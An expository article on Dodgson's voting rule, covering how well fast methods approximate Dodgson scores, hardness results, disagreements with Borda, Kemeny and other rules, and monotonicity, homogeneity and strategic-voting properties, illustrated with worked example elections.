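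Larger errors require more careful design. In the earlier example where a* could pass four rivals separately with 3, 4, 6 and 12 swaps, the error depends on the length of the push that passes all four together:

| Length of the joint push | Greedy's answer | Dodgson score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 13 | 25 | 13 | 1.92 |
| 18 | 25 | 18 | 1.39 |
| 24 | 25 | 24 | 1.04 |

Greedy chooses the joint push immediately if it is short enough, and if it is much longer, missing it adds few extra swaps. Greedy comes close to its worst case only when the joint push is slightly too long to be chosen in every round. Random ballots seem unlikely to produce this pattern for many rivals at once, which suggests that greedy's typical ratio is well below its guarantee. Testing that prediction would require exact scores for the same ballots.

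## Does a nearly correct score pick the right winner?

A method can come close on every score and still elect the wrong candidate, because the leading scores may differ by less than its error. Ratliff (2002), in *A comparison of Dodgson’s method and the Borda count*, gives an election with 30 voters and no Condorcet winner:

| Voters | Order, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D |
| 7 | C, D, B, A |
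| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 3 | D, C, A, B |
| 7 | B, D, A, C |

B loses only to A, by 16 votes to 14, and needs two more votes. A loses only to D, by 17 to 13, and needs three. Both can gain each vote they need with one swap, so B wins with a score of 2, ahead of A with 3, D with 6 and C with 9. A method that returned 3.5 for B and the exact scores for the others would elect A. That error is within the guarantee for four candidates, a factor of H₃ ≈ 1.83, which allows any answer for B up to 3.67.

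The guarantee does exclude C and D. The elected candidate has the lowest estimate, so that estimate is no higher than B's, which is at most 3.67. If the method never underestimates, the elected candidate's true score is also at most 3.67. In general, a method with a guarantee of ρ elects someone whose Dodgson score is at most ρ times the lowest. But many candidates may have scores in that range, so the one elected could still rank far down by Dodgson score.

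### First place or nearly last

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that in an election with m candidates, it is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate is the sole Dodgson winner or ranks among roughly the last 6√m. With a million candidates, that means roughly the last 6,000.

The proof starts from the vertex cover problem: choose the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. Berman and Karpinski had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where K points are enough from those that need at least K + 6, even when every point has exactly three links.

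The election resembles the earlier one built from set cover, with links replacing elements and points replacing sets. Moving a* to the top of a point's ballot takes it past the three links that end at that point. A second ballot for each point serves the same purpose as the balance ballots.

The new ingredient is a huge set F of candidates whose scores hardly depend on the network. The construction places those scores between the two possible scores of a*. For a network of 2,200 points with K = 1,320, the formulas in the proof give 4,400 voters, 1,064,801 candidates and these scores:

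| Candidate | Dodgson score |
|---|---|
| a*, if 1,320 points are enough | At most 1,059,960 |
| Each of the 1,059,300 candidates in F | 1,062,601 to 1,063,640 |
| a*, if every cover needs at least 1,326 points | At least 1,064,100 |

The remaining 5,500 candidates all score at least 1,064,800. So a* is either the sole winner or behind more than a million others.

Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always rank the Dodgson winner in the top half and the candidates from the very end of the Dodgson ranking in the bottom half. Caragiannis and colleagues also conclude that no fast method can always elect a candidate who ranks high. That conclusion needs a further argument, because a method could elect a member of F without determining where a* belongs.

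### Reversals between voting rules

Social choice theorists had already found large disagreements between Dodgson's rule and simpler ones. With four candidates, the Borda count gives a candidate three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. In the 30-voter election, it elects A with 49 points to B's 48.

Ratliff proved that with four or more candidates, the Dodgson winner can finish anywhere in the Borda ranking, even last. The same holds for plurality, which counts only first places, and for every other rule that awards points by position. But a Condorcet winner never comes last under Borda.

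The proof uses groups of ballots such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every candidate appears once in each position, so every positional rule gives a tie, but the head-to-head majorities form a cycle. Ratliff combines several cycles so that A needs 8 more votes while B, C and D need 14, 13 and 11. Ratliff then makes multiple copies of these ballots and adds a group that determines the positional ranking but is too small to change the Dodgson winner.

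The two rules can disagree because Borda counts the margins of victories as well as defeats. A candidate who beats one rival by a huge margin gains Borda points that help against every other candidate, but winning by more than necessary doesn't improve a candidate's Dodgson score.

Dodgson's rule also conflicts with Kemeny's, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the voters on the most pairs of candidates. *A comparison of Dodgson's method and Kemeny's rule* (Ratliff, 2001) explains the conflict geometrically. Dodgson's rule finds the nearest election with a Condorcet winner, while Kemeny's finds the nearest complete ranking. The Dodgson winner can appear anywhere in the Kemeny ranking. Conversely, *The Dodgson ranking and its relation to Kemeny’s method and Slater’s rule* (Klamler, 2004) showed that the Kemeny winner can appear anywhere in the Dodgson ranking. The winner under Slater's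 rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results, can also appear anywhere in the Dodgson ranking.

The Dodgson ranking can be the exact reverse of the Borda ranking, or of the Copeland ranking, which counts head-to-head victories. Caragiannis and colleagues offer their hardness theorem as an explanation. This explanation works for Borda and Copeland, which are quick to compute, but not for Kemeny and Slater, which are themselves NP-hard. Simple rules usually found the Dodgson winner in McCabe-Dansted's random elections, so the reversals do not show that disagreement is common.

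### An approximation as a voting rule

Caragiannis and colleagues reply that a method for approximating scores is itself a voting rule, because it elects the candidate with the lowest estimate. They argue that a lower Dodgson score makes a candidate more desirable, so a good rule should elect someone with a low score, whatever that candidate's rank.

Caragiannis and colleagues (2014) add that the ranking is hard to approximate only when the scores are very similar. The network election supports this claim, since the two possible scores of a* differ by only about 0.4%, even though more than a million candidates have scores between them. Anyone who measures quality by swaps has little reason to care which of these candidates wins.

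The reply works only if ratios between scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make almost any error look negligible as a ratio. Dodgson scores have a natural zero, the score of a Condorcet winner, which is a good reason not to shift them. But ratios can still exaggerate small differences. In the 30-voter election, A's score is 50% higher than B's, a difference of one swap.

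If we use an approximation as a voting rule, we should also ask whether it treats voters and candidates sensibly. Dodgson's rule fails two basic tests, monotonicity and homogeneity, so an approximation could improve on it in these respects.

### Monotonicity

A rule is monotonic if a winner still wins after some voters move that candidate up and change nothing else. This differs from score monotonicity, which sequential greedy fails but Dodgson's rule satisfies. Brandt gives an example by Fishburn in which more support makes the Dodgson winner lose:

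| Voters | Order, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 15 | C, A, D, B |
| 9 | B, D, C, A |
| 9 | A, B, D, C |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 5 | B, A, C, D |

A needs three more votes against C, who is directly above A on 24 ballots, so A's score is 3. C needs only two more votes against B, but another candidate always ranks between them, so C's score is 4. Suppose two voters in the last row move A above B. Their ballots become A, B, C, D, with B directly above C. C's score falls to 2, A's stays at 3, and C wins.

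The 2014 paper proves that no monotonic rule can approximate Dodgson scores with a guaranteed ratio below 2, even with unlimited computing time. In the smallest version of the proof, 18 voters rank five candidates. Three of them, a, b and c, each need two more votes against one of the others, and each vote takes two swaps, so all three score 4. The other two candidates score at least 13, so electing either would break such a guarantee.

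Suppose the rule elects a, and two voters who rank b, a, c at the top then move a above b. This halves c's score to 2, because c can now pass b with one swap on each of those ballots, while a still scores 4. A monotonic rule must still elect a, so its estimate for c is at least its estimate for a, which is at least 4, twice c's true score. If the rule elects b or c instead, the same argument works with the candidates' roles exchanged.

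A rule can achieve a ratio of 2 by selecting the Dodgson winners along with every candidate who would have been a Dodgson winner before some voters moved that candidate up. It gives all these winners the highest Dodgson score among them.

To see why the ratio is at most 2, suppose y won before moving up, and let z be any other candidate. On the old ballots, z could make the same pushes as on the new ones, adding at most one place to each push to pass y. Every push is at least one place long, so z's old score was at most twice its new score. Since y's old score was no higher than z's and has not risen, y's score is now at most twice z's.

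Checking every possible set of earlier ballots takes exponential time. The polynomial-time version uses linear programs to estimate how high each rival's score could have been, by adding one place to every push that stops short of y. Its guarantee is 2H_(m−1), which is of order log m.

The repair ensures that a winner remains among the winners, but not that it remains the only one. In the 43-voter election, A still wins after the change, but C becomes a second winner. If the tie-break favours C, A still loses the office by gaining support.

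### Homogeneity

A rule is homogeneous if replacing each voter with the same number of identical voters never changes the winner. Brandt shows with 12 voters that Dodgson's rule fails this test too:

| Voters | Order, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 2 | D, C, A, B |
| 2 | B, C, A, D |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, B, C, A |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | A, D, B, C |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |

A loses only to C, by eight votes to four, and has a score of 3. D loses to A by seven to five and ties with B and C, so it needs 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 swaps. With t copies of the electorate, A needs 2t + 1 swaps and D needs t + 3, because margins of defeat grow with the electorate but one vote is always enough to break a tie. Two copies give a tie between A and D, and with three copies D wins, with 6 swaps to A's 7.

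The deficit count equals the Dodgson score for every candidate here, so it fails in the same way. Tideman's rule, which adds up the margins of defeat, gives A a score of 4 and D a score of 2. Copying the electorate multiplies both scores by the same number, so D wins however many copies are made.

Ties also explain why requiring homogeneity makes an approximation so much less accurate. To prove its lower bound, the 2014 paper constructs an election in which candidate b loses to nobody but ties with many rivals, while every other candidate loses to someone. In one version, with 1,024 voters and 2,049 candidates, b ties with 511 rivals. They are placed so that b must move up on at least nine ballots to pass them all, and on each of these ballots b first has to pass 512 fillers. So b's score is at least 9 × 512 + 511 = 5,119, while another candidate, a, has a score of at most 2.

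A homogeneous rule that elects b is therefore wrong by a factor of more than 2,500. If it elects anyone else, we can make the ratio as large as we like by copying the electorate, because b's score stays below 10,000 while everyone else's grows without limit. In general, a homogeneous rule's ratio must be at least of order m log m. Neither sequential greedy nor the LP-based algorithm can be homogeneous, because both guarantee much smaller ratios.

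A variant of Tideman's rule achieves this order. It gives a Condorcet winner a score of 0. For every other candidate, it multiplies Tideman's score by m and adds m(log₂ m + 1). The added term covers the swaps needed to break ties. If a candidate ties with several rivals, some ballot ranks at least half of them above that candidate. Moving the candidate to the top of that ballot breaks at least half of the ties, and repeating this breaks them all using at most log₂ m + 1 ballots. The ratio is at most m(log₂ m + 3).

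The table shows the guarantees of these fast methods for ten candidates:

| Method | Guaranteed ratio | Monotonic | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based algorithm | 2.83 | No | No |
| Its monotonic version | 5.66 | Yes | No |
| Tideman's rule, rescaled | 63.2 | Yes | Yes |

The lower bound for homogeneity depends on counting a tie as one vote short of a win. Under the definition that requires only a tie, b would already have a score of 0, and the argument would fail.

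### How the exact and simplified rules respond to strategic voting

A group of voters can manipulate an election if misreporting their rankings gets them a winner they all prefer. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, from July 2026, compares Dodgson's rule with Simplified Dodgson, which elects the candidate with the lowest deficit count.

In the Perturbed Culture model, where θ is each voter's chance of adopting the reference ranking, both rules have the same threshold:

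θ = (m − 2)/(4m − 5).

As the electorate grows, the probability that some group can manipulate the result approaches 1 below this threshold and 0 above it. With five candidates, the threshold is 0.2, compared with about 0.14 (1/7) for ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, which also elect Condorcet winners.

Outside this model, filler candidates can make the exact rule more vulnerable. The paper gives an election with 100 voters:

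| Voters | Order, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 36 | B, A, C, D, E |
| 12 | C, D, A, B, E |
| 12 | C, E, A, B, D |

A is the Condorcet winner. If the 36 voters who prefer B report B, C, D, E, A instead, A needs 11 more votes against C. Each takes at least two swaps because D or E is ranked between C and A, so A's Dodgson score is 22. B needs 15 votes against A, who is directly above B on 64 ballots, so B wins with a score of 15. Under Simplified Dodgson, A needs 11 votes and B needs 15, so A still wins. The paper proves that no other group can manipulate the simplified rule in this election either.

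It is unclear how often this difference matters. The paper tested both rules on 11,215 sets of ballots derived from Netflix film ratings and 10,044 from political elections. Among sets with at least five candidates, the confirmed manipulation rates for the two rules differed by less than half a percentage point. But the software left about 5% of cases undecided for the exact rule, so that rule's true manipulation rate could be noticeably higher.

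### The exact rule or a substitute

Fishburn called Dodgson's rule "the least attractive function in my opinion" among those that elect Condorcet winners. Brandt points out that ranked pairs and Schulze's rule are quick to compute and avoid the faults above. But these rules are not designed to elect a candidate with a low Dodgson score, so someone who wants a winner only a few swaps away from being a Condorcet winner may want a substitute that follows the Dodgson score more closely.

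Simpson's rule, also called maximin, is an alternative to Tideman's rule. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) proved that a maximin winner's Dodgson score is at most m² times the lowest, where m is the number of candidates. A candidate whose largest deficit is d can win by moving to the top of d ballots for each rival. This takes at most m²d swaps, and the Dodgson score cannot be below d. Maximin is also monotonic and homogeneous, but its bound for ten candidates is 100, compared with 63.2 for Tideman's rule.

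Neither substitute removes all of Dodgson's faults, as another of Brandt's examples shows:

| Voters | Order, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 10 | D, A, B, C |
| 8 | B, C, A, D |
| 7 | C, A, B, D |
| 4 | D, C, A, B |

D is the Dodgson winner, even though a majority of the 15 voters rank D last and D loses to every other candidate. Each defeat is by one vote, so moving D up three places to the top of one ballot is enough to reverse them all. This gives D a score of 3, and the next lowest is C's, at 4. Tideman's rule and maximin also elect D, since all of D's defeats are narrow.

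Avoiding such winners can mean approximating the Dodgson score poorly. In a larger electorate, D could still lose every contest by one vote and score 3, while the other candidates' scores grew with the number of voters. The 2014 paper proves that any rule that never elects a candidate who loses to every other candidate must have an approximation ratio at least proportional to the number of voters.

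The case for a substitute is stronger when the goal is to choose a winner. Tideman's rule uses only the head-to-head margins, and neither gaining support nor copying the whole electorate can make a winner lose. Ranked pairs or Schulze's rule is a better choice if electing D in the last example seems unacceptable. The exact score is more useful for finding how many changes a candidate would need to win, which is how Dodgson used such counts in 1876.
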